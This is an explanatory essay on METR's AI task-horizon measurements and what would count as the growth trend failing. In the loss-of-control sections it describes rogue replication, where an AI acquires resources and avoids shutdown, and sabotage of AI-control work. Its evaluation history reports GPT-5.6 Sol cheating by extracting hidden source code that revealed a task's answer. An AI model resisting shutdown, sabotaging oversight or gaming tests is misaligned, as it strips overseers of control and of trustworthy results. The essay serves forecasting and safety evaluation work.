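# AI task-horizon growth as a prediction that could fail

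## What a task horizon is and why loss-of-control arguments use it

In writing about AI risk, loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and humans can no longer correct or stop them. People who write such scenarios often hold a view known as short timelines, which is that AI able to replace top human researchers will arrive within a few years. A well-known example is *AI 2027*, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project that assigns dates to its events.

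Critics often complain that loss-of-control scenarios are too speculative to test, because they describe events that have not happened and systems that do not exist yet. The linguist Emily Bender (2026) makes a broader complaint in *Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that scientists who speak earnestly of thinking machines rely on their audience's familiarity with "the speculative worlds of science fiction". In *「超知能」近づく？*, an opinion piece in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Bender object to the phrase "rogue model" because it assigns to a product responsibility that belongs to the company behind it.

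The complaint is reasonable about the later steps of these scenarios, but many of them start from a measurable trend. Since March 2025 the research group METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) has measured how long a task AI systems can complete, and has found that this length doubles every few months. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, which criticises METR's benchmark, quotes the AI Futures Project calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". A trend with numbers and dates can turn out wrong, and some forecasters already treat this one as a prediction that could fail. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant models handling eight-hour tasks by that August. Models did not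 reach that length, and he concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, but not by much. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) compared the trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google and judged that it badly overstates what AI does in real work.

METR's chart measures only one of the things that loss-of-control arguments depend on, so testing the trend is not the same as testing the scenarios. People worried about AI safety have used the chart as evidence of approaching catastrophe, but The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that it does not measure the likelihood of an AI takeover.

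### How METR computes a horizon

An AI agent's task horizon, which METR calls its "time horizon", is the length of task that the agent is estimated to have a given chance of completing, such as 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human needs to do the task. An agent here means a language model plus a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and runs it step by step.

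OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is a useful example because its horizon is well inside the range that METR's tasks cover. METR estimates its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 26 minutes. Newer models score far higher, but METR has warned since May 2026 that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes those capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

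METR measures every model on a fixed set of tasks, called a task suite. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, used 170 tasks. Sixty-six of them are single steps that take 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Most of the rest come from HCAST and take from one minute to 30 hours. In one 56-minute task, the agent has to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another and write a program that does it. Seven more tasks, from RE-Bench, are machine-learning research problems with a fixed length of eight hours.

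To estimate how long each task takes a person, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks while being timed. Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 of these timed attempts, called baselines, totalling 2,529 hours, and used researchers' estimates for 21 tasks that had none. Only successful attempts count towards a task's length. This matters a good deal for the harder tasks, because only 286 of the 558 baselines on HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded. When several people succeed, METR takes the geometric mean of their times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task's length is two hours, rather than the two and a half hours an ordinary average would give.

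Next the agent attempts the same tasks, about eight times each in the original paper, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. For tasks scored on a sliding scale, METR sets the pass mark at human level. On RE-Bench, this is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Reviewers also look for attempts in which the agent passed by cheating and mark them as failures.

The last step is to fit a curve through the results. If t is the human time for a task, the estimated chance p that the agent succeeds is

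p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

This is a logistic curve, an S-shape that falls from near 1 on very short tasks towards 0 on very long ones. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, going from one minute to two counts the same as going from one hour to two. For each agent, METR picks the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It also gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

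The number h is the 50% horizon. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel, the exponent is zero and p is 1/2. For the 80% horizon, success has to be four times as likely as failure, which requires β(ln h − ln t) = ln 4. Solving for t gives the expression that Alexander Barry sets out in a technical note for METR (2026):

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

So β, the steepness of the curve, fixes how far the 80% horizon lies below the 50% one. GPT-5's two horizons differ by a factor of about 5.3, which implies a β of roughly 0.83. Putting that back into the formula gives the whole curve:

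| Human time for the task | GPT-5's estimated chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 10 minutes | 90% |
| 26 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

GPT-5's success rate declines slowly as tasks get longer. It fails 10% of ten-minute tasks but still has about a one-in-four chance of completing a full day's work, and the 50% horizon alone doesn't show either figure.

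### Common misreadings

Sydney Von Arx of METR has said that people are "reading too much into the graph", a remark cited by the journalist Derek Thompson. GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes measures task difficulty in hours of human work, but the most common mistake is to read it as the time the agent can run on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, partly because they can often write a program in one go where a person would build it in stages. Another mistake is to count many short tasks as one long task. METR would treat a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could split them. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only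 to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

The human times used to measure task horizons are also longer than many readers assume, because the people being timed are skilled but new to each task, like a new hire or a freelance contractor. On a small set of METR's own software issues, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A job that takes a contractor two hours would therefore take a maintainer about 7 to 24 minutes. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would have predicted. A two-hour horizon is therefore little evidence that an agent could replace two hours of an experienced employee's work.

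A claim such as "AI can now do two-hour tasks" also needs to specify the kind of work, because horizons differ widely between domains. The tasks used to measure them come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and results that a program can check. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, reports that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but are 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require using a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models are poor at interpreting images. He puts the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, at about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

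A 50% horizon of two hours describes average success across tasks of about that length, and the success rate on any one of them can be much higher or lower. METR looked at GPT-5's record on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third of them, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This matters to users because trying again did not help on the tasks GPT-5 always failed. It also shows that human time is an incomplete measure of how hard a task is for an AI, since GPT-5 always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on others of nearly the same length.

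A model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily be trusted with every shorter task. Kwa notes that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, particularly where mistakes are serious and hard to spot. METR does not publish horizons at that level because it cannot measure them. Measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost none of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, so every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

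Finally, the estimates are much less precise than figures given to the minute suggest. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa writes that he has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5. The 80% horizon is not an independent check, because it comes from the same two-parameter curve. But much of the error is common to all models, since a suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises every model's estimate. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the slope of the trend than in any single point on it, and arguments about short timelines rely mostly on the slope.

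### Why task length matters to these arguments

Task length is thought to matter for two reasons. First, an AI system that escaped human control would have to carry out long plans. In one version, which METR calls rogue replication, the system acquires the money and computers it needs to run independently of humans, keeps them, and avoids shutdown. This would take many dependent steps while people tried to interrupt it, and an agent that could not stay on track for more than an hour's worth of work would soon fail. Second, agents that can do longer tasks could automate AI research. Valuable jobs tend to consist of loosely defined projects that last days or weeks, as the writer Benjamin Todd observes, so an agent limited to one-hour tasks can help a researcher but cannot replace one. If agents could take over whole projects, AI might speed up its own development. According to METR's *Forecasting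 the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, some economic models have many years of progress at the current rate happening within months, which would leave people little time to notice and correct a dangerous system. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that a naive extrapolation puts this kind of self-improvement less than a year away, and that if it comes that soon it would probably go very badly.

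METR has itself used the horizon to judge this risk. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) described its GPT-5 evaluation as a step towards assessing "catastrophic loss of control". When METR evaluated a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, in November 2025, it named two precursors of an AI takeover: rogue replication, and AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast. It then projected the horizon trend six months ahead on aggressive assumptions and got an upper bound below 20 hours. METR considered that too short for either precursor, partly because agents had usually done worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks. It therefore rated the risk of takeover from OpenAI's models over that period as very low, provided the trend held. It did not rule out that a model could sabotage work inside an AI company and so weaken later attempts to keep AI under control, which would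 require neither precursor and which a horizon would not reveal.

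## What the trend predicts and what would count as failure

METR's trend is a formula for the 50% horizon of the best available model:

h(t) = h0 · 2^(t/T)

Here t is the number of months since a chosen starting date, h0 is the horizon on that date, and T is the horizon's doubling time in months.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated the doubling time at 3.6 months (95% interval 2.1 to 4.9), using an updated task suite with longer tasks. If the trend continues, it will reach 200 hours, or five 40-hour weeks of skilled human work, in July 2027. That is eight months later, or about 2.2 doublings, so the trend line must stand at about 200 / 2^(8/3.6) = 43 hours in November 2026. This figure is a point on the fitted line, not any one model's score, but it is consistent with *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra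 can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

An error in the starting value has a limited effect on the forecast. If the true figure in November were half as large, the trend would reach 200 hours one doubling time later, in about November 2027. An error in T has a larger effect the further ahead the forecast goes, because it compounds.

### Three claims in one formula

People who use the formula to argue for short timelines rely on three claims, any of which can fail while the others remain true. The first is that growth is exponential, meaning that the horizon multiplies by the same factor in every period of equal length. The second is that the rate holds, so T stays near 3.6 months. The third is that growth on the task suite carries over to real work.

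The rate has already changed while growth stayed roughly exponential. Greenblatt estimated in August 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. So far, the horizon has mostly grown faster than older predictions. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their original trend and predicted a horizon of one working month, 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Starting from 43 hours and doubling every 3.6 months, models would reach that horizon in June 2027. Even if the doubling time immediately returned to seven months, they would reach it around January 2028, still before the original range.

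Exponential growth could give way to something slower or faster. Kwa's January note for METR mentions a good argument for the faster case. An AI that could do any intellectual work would have no upper limit on task length, so the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. The formula would then fail, and AI would reach long horizons sooner than predicted. A levelling-off is hard to predict because the early part of an S-shaped curve looks like an exponential. METR gives this as a reason for not fitting an S-curve, since small differences in the data would produce very different ceilings. A good exponential fit up to now is therefore weak evidence against a later slowdown.

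Transfer concerns the gap between two horizons. Let g be the horizon on the task suite divided by the horizon in real work. If g stays constant, real work follows the same curve with a delay of T · log2(g) months, where T is the doubling time in months. Naam calculates gaps of 33 for OpenAI's internal work and 41 for Google's, at 80% success, with the benchmark horizon estimated from a general capability index. If gaps of that size stayed fixed, they would delay growth in the real-work horizon by 18 or 19 months at a doubling time of 3.6 months, or by about three years at seven months. The growth would still come, but a gap that keeps widening is much worse for the prediction.

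### Which readings would tell the rates apart

Every row in the table starts from a task horizon of 43 hours. The seven-month row uses the average doubling time from 2019 to 2025, and the 2.1-month and 4.9-month rows use the ends of METR's interval.

| Doubling time | February 2027 | May 2027 | July 2027 | November 2027 | Reaches 200 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 months | 116 hours | 312 hours | 603 hours | 2,257 hours | April 2027 |
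| 3.6 months | 77 hours | 137 hours | 201 hours | 433 hours | July 2027 |
| 4.9 months | 66 hours | 100 hours | 133 hours | 235 hours | October 2027 |
| 7 months | 58 hours | 78 hours | 95 hours | 141 hours | March 2028 |

A reading in February 2027 would do little to distinguish the three slower rates, which predict values between 58 and 77 hours. According to Kwa's note, the error range on a METR horizon has historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for models near the top of the suite. A single good measurement can distinguish two rates only once their predictions differ by about that much. This happens in April 2027 for doubling times of 2.1 and 3.6 months, in July 2027 for 3.6 and seven months, and in January 2028 for 3.6 and 4.9 months.

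If the best model in July 2027 has a measured time horizon of 200 hours, with an error range of 100 to 400, that would nearly rule out a doubling time of seven months but not one of 4.9 months. A measurement of 95 hours would be evidence against the trend, but its range of 48 to 190 hours would still include the 133 hours that a 4.9-month doubling time predicts. Missing the July date would not refute METR's forecast, because METR's interval includes October.

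These calculations hold the starting value fixed, and testing them requires a suite with tasks of the right length. The suite METR used until the November update had no tasks over 30 hours, so it cannot establish whether a model has a horizon of 200 hours.

### How long a flat run has to last

A stall is a lasting fall in growth to well below the predicted rate. Any cut-off is a matter of judgement, but a doubling time of seven months is reasonable because it is about half the predicted speed, and anything slower would fall below even the long-run average. A workable criterion is a fitted doubling time of seven months or more for the leading models released over at least a year, with the whole error range above 4.9 months.

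One disappointing model would not be nearly enough to show that the trend had failed. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, going from 12 hours to 66 takes almost nine months. A model released nine months later could also measure 12 hours, and the two results together would hardly count against the trend.

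With several models, the question is how precisely they fix the slope. Suppose METR measures n leading models, one every d months, and each has a 95% error range of a factor f in either direction. By the standard formula for fitting a straight line, the 95% margin on the growth rate, in doublings per month, is

margin = log2(f) / (d · √(n(n² − 1)/12))

The predicted rate is 1/3.6, or 0.28 doublings per month. Take f = 2 and a new model every two months. Three models with identical scores leave a margin of 0.35, so growth at the predicted rate could still be hiding in the noise. A fourth brings the margin down to 0.22, and the flat run then contradicts the prediction. The same calculation for other cases gives the length of a perfectly flat run that would rule out each doubling time:

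| Error range of each measurement | To rule out 3.6 months | To rule out 4.9 months | To rule out 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.5 | 3 models, 4 months | 4 models, 6 months | 4 models, 6 months |
| Factor of 2 | 4 models, 6 months | 5 models, 8 months | 6 models, 10 months |
| Factor of 5.5 (the upper side for Opus 4.6) | 7 models, 12 months | 8 models, 14 months | 10 models, 18 months |

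A slowdown is harder to detect than a complete stop. If growth slowed to exactly one doubling every seven months, it would take ten models over 18 months to rule out a doubling time of 4.9 months, even with errors of only a factor of two.

The formula treats each model's error as independent, which is too pessimistic because errors shared by all models have little effect on the slope. But it is also too optimistic, because real models scatter around any trend, and a developer's weaker release can look like the start of a plateau. More models also don't help once the suite has run out of hard tasks, since every new model then gets about the same score and a longer flat run only measures the suite's ceiling more precisely.

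### Recognising a reversal

A reversal means that newer leading models score lower than older ones on the same tasks under the same conditions. The tasks and conditions must match because METR's estimates can change even when the models have not. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January, the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. In March, a correction to the curve-fitting lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%.

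A horizon can fall even when performance improves. Alexander Barry of METR took Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success. This made the model's record strictly better, but its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled. Without failures on the easy tasks, the fitted curve became steeper and crossed the 50% line at a shorter task length.

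Comparing two published horizons is a poor test for a reversal. A better test would run both models on the same version of the suite with the same tools and compare them task by task, which removes the luck of which tasks the suite happens to contain. A lower success rate would count as a reversal if it were statistically clear and appeared in new flagship models from at least two developers, since one developer might just have released a cheaper model. Kwa considers it pointless to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best, and the same should apply to small drops.

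### Recognising a failure to transfer

Measuring transfer requires a horizon for real work, measured with the same models and at the same success rate as the horizon on the suite. For many models, the 50% horizon is about five times the 80% horizon, so comparing one with the other would show a gap even if performance on the suite transferred fully to real work. The human times also have to be comparable. Employees who know the code work much faster than METR's contractors, so a company that measures tasks by how long its employees take will find a large gap even if the AI performs equally well in both settings.

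Because of these difficulties, the change in the gap is more informative than its size. If the horizon on the suite doubles every T months and the gap doubles every G months, the horizon in real work grows by 1/T − 1/G doublings per month. With T at 3.6 months and a gap that doubles every 7.2 months, the horizon in real work doubles only every 7.2 months. If the gap doubles every 3.6 months, the horizon in real work doesn't grow at all, even though the horizon on METR's chart keeps rising. It would be fair to count the prediction as failed if, over at least a year, the horizon in real work takes at least twice as long to double as the horizon on the suite.

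A large but steady gap would not meet this criterion. Kwa and colleagues saw this pattern in their own task suite, where models did worse on messier tasks than on less messy ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. They did not rule out a meaningfully slower trend on the work AI would have to automate to replace software engineers.

### Other explanations for a missed prediction

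Suppose the best published horizon in November 2027 is 60 hours. Someone who believes in the trend could still blame the measurement rather than the models. The physicist Pierre Duhem described this kind of problem in 1906, when he argued that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone. Deriving a prediction also requires assumptions about instruments and conditions, which philosophers call auxiliary assumptions. If the prediction fails, we can conclude only that the hypothesis or at least one of these assumptions is false.

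Blaming an auxiliary assumption is sometimes right. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory and proposed an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune where they had calculated it would be. They also proposed an unseen planet to explain Mercury's orbit, but never found it. Karl Popper accepted a rescue only if it made the theory more testable, as the Neptune proposal did. Imre Lakatos judged a research programme by its adjustments over time, calling it progressive if they lead to new predictions that come true and degenerating if they only explain away each failure after the fact.

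The prediction of 200 hours depends on at least four auxiliary assumptions: the suite has enough long tasks, the agent's prompts and tools bring out what the model can do, METR treats cheating consistently, and the models METR measures are close to the best that exist. Three of the four are fairly easy to check.

*Suite ceiling.* A missed prediction could be blamed on a task suite too easy to measure the best models. This excuse has been plausible before. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, warned in April that the chart might soon be obsolete, and METR replaced the suite in November. The excuse can be tested on the longest tasks, because a model at the ceiling passes most of them, while a model that has stalled keeps failing them. If the best models of 2027 fail most 100-hour tasks and the suite has plenty of them, the ceiling does not explain the miss.

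Errors in estimated task times are harder to dismiss. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January suite, and according to Faisal most human times in the new suite are estimates too. If the estimates for long tasks are consistently too low, growth will seem to slow down when it hasn't. ErnestScribbler (2026) suggests in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would create a similar bias by making those tasks look shorter than they are. Outsiders can't test for this, but METR could check its records of who attempted what.

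*Weak prompting and tools.* METR tries each new model on a small set of practice tasks, picks a scaffold that suits it, and afterwards checks whether the model had a large enough token budget, which limits how much text it can process and produce. Anyone who thinks the result understates a model's ability can rerun the test with better tools. When METR moved from its own evaluation software to another system, it ran five models on the same tasks in both. The largest change was for GPT-4o, whose time horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0. That is a factof about 1.5, or two months of growth at the predicted rate, and part of it was probably noise. Newer models may depend more on their tools, so the figure is only a guide, but an effect of this size couldn't explain a year without progress.

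METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with its standard scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its measured horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating attempts. The remedy is to publish the horizon under each reasonable rule for handling them. If one rule puts a model on the trend and another shows a stall, the result can't count for or against the prediction. Prompts can also affect how often a model cheats, so their wording has to stay the same for every model.

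If published horizons fall below the trend, its defenders can claim that companies have stronger models they haven't released. Of the possible excuses, this is the hardest for outsiders to check. METR publishes horizons only for public models, and warns readers not to treat its page as a complete record of the most capable models. In spring 2026 the page listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as recent models without a horizon. Even an evaluator with private access may be unable to publish enough to settle the question. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Even if a company does have a much better model, the claim is no use as a defence of the trend while readers can't check it. They can check it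 if the company later releases the model, or if an independent evaluator measures it and is allowed to publish the number.

### Would the test have caught a failure?

A prediction that comes true is not much evidence for a claim if it would have come true even if the claim were false. This idea is central to the philosopher Deborah Mayo's account of testing, in which a claim passes a severe test only if the test would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were. Critics of the METR chart make a version of this point. *How to game the METR plot* argues that the trend "pops out almost tautologically" because METR assumes a logistic curve, adds models mainly when it expects them to push the frontier, and uses the kind of tasks that developers are trying to improve on.

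The objection about selection is partly right. A line drawn through record-holders cannot show a decline, and a gap with no new records is easy to overlook. But METR also publishes results for models that did not set records. Its original data covered 33 models, of which 17 were the best available when they came out, so a reader can look for a plateau among the others. The logistic curve does not guarantee steady growth either. If the new models released in a year solved no additional tasks, their horizons would stay flat. The developers' interest in similar tasks is a more serious concern, mainly because it could make the suite a poor guide to other work. The growth on the suite itself would still be real.

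How severely the chart tests the trend also depends on how precisely the task suite measures horizons. A complete halt in growth would show within six to ten months if the estimates had errors of a factor of two, but it could take a year and a half with errors like those for Opus 4.6. The chart was therefore a much weaker test in early 2026 than a year earlier.

### What defenders would have to commit to

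Settling auxiliary assumptions before the result is in keeps them from becoming excuses. Cotra's January 2026 forecast partly does this. It named a benchmark and gave a median of 24 hours for the best 50% horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. By March, Cotra was already calling the software forecasts much too conservative, which was possible because the prediction was specific.

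A defender of the current trend would need to name the version of the suite and the number of tasks it must contain at the relevant length. They would need to fix the scaffold and token budget, or agree to accept the best result from a stated list, and say in advance how they will count cheating. They would also need to say whether the prediction covers only the best public model, which rules out appealing to a secret one later, or all models, which requires naming an evaluator whose published figure they will accept.

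The slow end of METR's interval gives 235 hours in November 2027. The rate would have failed if the best public model's entire error range fell below that, which means a reading under about 117 hours if the error is a factor of two. Critics should make a matching commitment. A doubling time of seven months gives 141 hours on the same date, so a reading above about 280 hours would rule out a return to the old pace. A reading between 117 and 280 hours would leave the argument open, and both sides would have to agree beforehand not to claim it as a win.

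## METR's benchmark measurements from March 2025 to November 2026

When METR published its first results in March 2025, AI models were improving quickly on benchmarks but could not reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggested that task length was the reason, since agents mostly had the knowledge and skill for each step but struggled to string many steps together.

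### The original study

Kwa and colleagues measured 16 models released between 2019 and 2025, 12 of them among the most capable of their time. GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, reached about 110 minutes, an increase of between 11 and 12 doublings. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the 50% horizons gave a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons doubled every 204 days.

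The early part of that line depends on 66 tasks that take people a few seconds, because models from before 2023 are too weak to measure on anything harder. Kwa and colleagues therefore removed those tasks, fitted a new line to the models from 2023 to 2025, and extended it backwards. The new line agreed with the trend since 2019, although growth in the later period was about 20% faster.

The time a task took humans predicted the models' success fairly well. The logarithm of that time accounted for about 80% of the variation in average success rates, and different models tended to pass and fail the same tasks. The researchers also read transcripts of failed attempts to see what had improved. A GPT-4 model from November 2023 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 failures. OpenAI's later o1 did this in only 2 of 32 failures, but it gave up too early in 16, twice as many as GPT-4.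 The two sets of failures are not quite comparable, because o1 solved more tasks and failed on harder ones.

Growth already seemed to be speeding up. The o3 model lay above the long-run line by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006), and a fit to the 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of 143 days. Kwa and colleagues also tried the method on SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of bug fixes and other changes to open-source software, and got a doubling time of about 70 days. They suspected that the benchmark's time labels partly explained the shorter figure. The labels are estimates for an engineer who already knows the code a little, so they may understate the time for easy tasks more than for hard ones. For example, tasks that really take 10 and 80 minutes are three doublings apart, but labelling the first as 5 minutes puts them four doublings apart, so the same improvement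 looks faster.

### The same method in other domains

A trend in software tasks might not hold in other domains. In July 2025 METR compared nine benchmarks from several domains. The median doubling time was about four months, with a range from 2.5 to 17 months. METR describes the trends as similarly exponential, but expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

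The doubling times imply very different growth over a year. A horizon that doubles every 2.5 months grows 28-fold, while one that doubles every 17 months grows by about 60%. The comparison therefore supports the claim that AI is improving at longer tasks in many fields, but not that one rate applies to all of them. It also excludes work that nobody knows how to score, since a benchmark needs a scoring rule.

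METR found that on some of these benchmarks, longer tasks were not reliably harder for the models. In such cases a horizon means little, because β, the steepness of the fitted curve, is close to zero. Suppose a model's success rate at a given task length rises from 50% to 55%. With GPT-5's β of 0.83 on METR's own tasks, the model's 50% horizon rises by 27%. With a β of 0.1, the same five-point increase multiplies the horizon by more than seven, which would look like almost three doublings.

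### The readings, model by model

METR has changed its task suite twice since the original study. The January 2026 version increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and METR used it to remeasure 14 earlier models. The table gives the figure from this version where there is one. All of these figures except those for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol predate METR's March correction to its curve fitting, so the uncorrected figures for recent models are somewhat too high.

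| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Task suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | – | 2025 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | January 2026 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.0 hours | 0.5 to 1.8 hours | January 2026 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.7 hours | 1.0 to 2.8 hours | January 2026 |
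| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1.8 hours | 0.8 to 3.9 hours | 2025 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | January 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.0 to 4.2 hours | 2025 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2.9 hours | 1.4 to 6.9 hours | 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | January 2026 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6.6 hours | – | January 2026 |
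| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | January 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | by May 2026 | above Opus 4.6, no reliable figure | – | January 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 hours, disputed | – | January 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | by November 2026 | about 40 hours | – | November 2026 |

Rows from different suites are not directly comparable. On the 2025 suite, where METR measured both models, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 2.9 hours and GPT-5 scored 2.3, but GPT-5.1-Codex-Max appears worse when its row is compared with a GPT-5 row from a different suite.

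The longest horizon grew about 12-fold in the year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, doubling every 3.3 months. At the original seven-month rate, it would have reached only about 3.3 hours by February 2026, well below even the lower end of Opus 4.6's interval.

Some of the apparent acceleration came from the choice of tasks. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old suite and 131 days on the January suite. For models released since 2024, it was 109 days on the old suite and 89 on the January one. METR included nearly the same models in both sets of estimates. The January suite lowered the estimates for older models and raised them for newer ones, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them.

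A growth rate calculated from only two measurements can easily mislead. METR's initial estimates were 394 minutes for GPT-5.2 and 870 minutes for Opus 4.6, which came out 56 days later. From these, a blog called AGI Progress Journal calculated a doubling time of 49 days and inferred that Anthropic had made a specific breakthrough. In March, METR removed a penalty on steep curves that had inflated the 50% horizons of the strongest models, which lowered its estimate for Opus 4.6 to 719 minutes, or about 12 hours.

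That figure also depends on a handful of tasks. About 15% of the suite is public, so a developer could have trained on it. When METR's Alexander Barry left out the public tasks, most models' 50% horizons moved by only 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all the difference came from RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning research problems. Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at one of these problems, which Opus 4.5 had failed every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 seems unusually good at this kind of optimisation problem in general. Barry suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can move an estimate.

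### Why readings above 16 hours became unreliable

To find the length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs longer tasks that the model mostly fails. By early 2026 it was running out of such tasks. Cotra, who works at METR, counted 19 tasks in the suite estimated to take more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

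No task in the suite was longer than 30 hours, so the 66-hour upper end of Opus 4.6's interval is an extrapolation along the fitted curve. How uncertain such extrapolations are follows from the formula. Barry's figures for Opus 4.6 imply a β of roughly 0.6. The next table shows the 50% horizon of a model with that slope, for different success rates on 30-hour tasks:

| Success rate on 30-hour tasks | Implied 50% horizon |
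|---|---|
| 55% | 42 hours |
| 60% | 59 hours |
| 70% | 123 hours |

Going from 55% to 70% nearly triples the horizon, and with only a few tasks of about that length, luck on one or two of them could account for the difference.

The lengths of the longest tasks are also the least certain, since most are estimates. Barry calculated that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. Errors of this size probably make the longest tasks look longer than they are, because overestimated tasks are more likely to be ranked among the longest. Barry's rough correction lowers the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30%, but he could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

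On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current suite. That limit is about half the length of the suite's longest task. From then until November, the chart could show that a model was better than Opus 4.6 but not by how much, so readers could hardly have used it to distinguish rapid growth from no growth.

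### How METR's procedure affects the numbers

METR now runs an agent six times on each task, down from about eight in the original study. This probably makes little difference, since GPT-5 got the same result every time on about two-thirds of the tasks near its horizon. The main source of error is the choice of tasks in the suite, which more attempts at the same tasks can't reduce.

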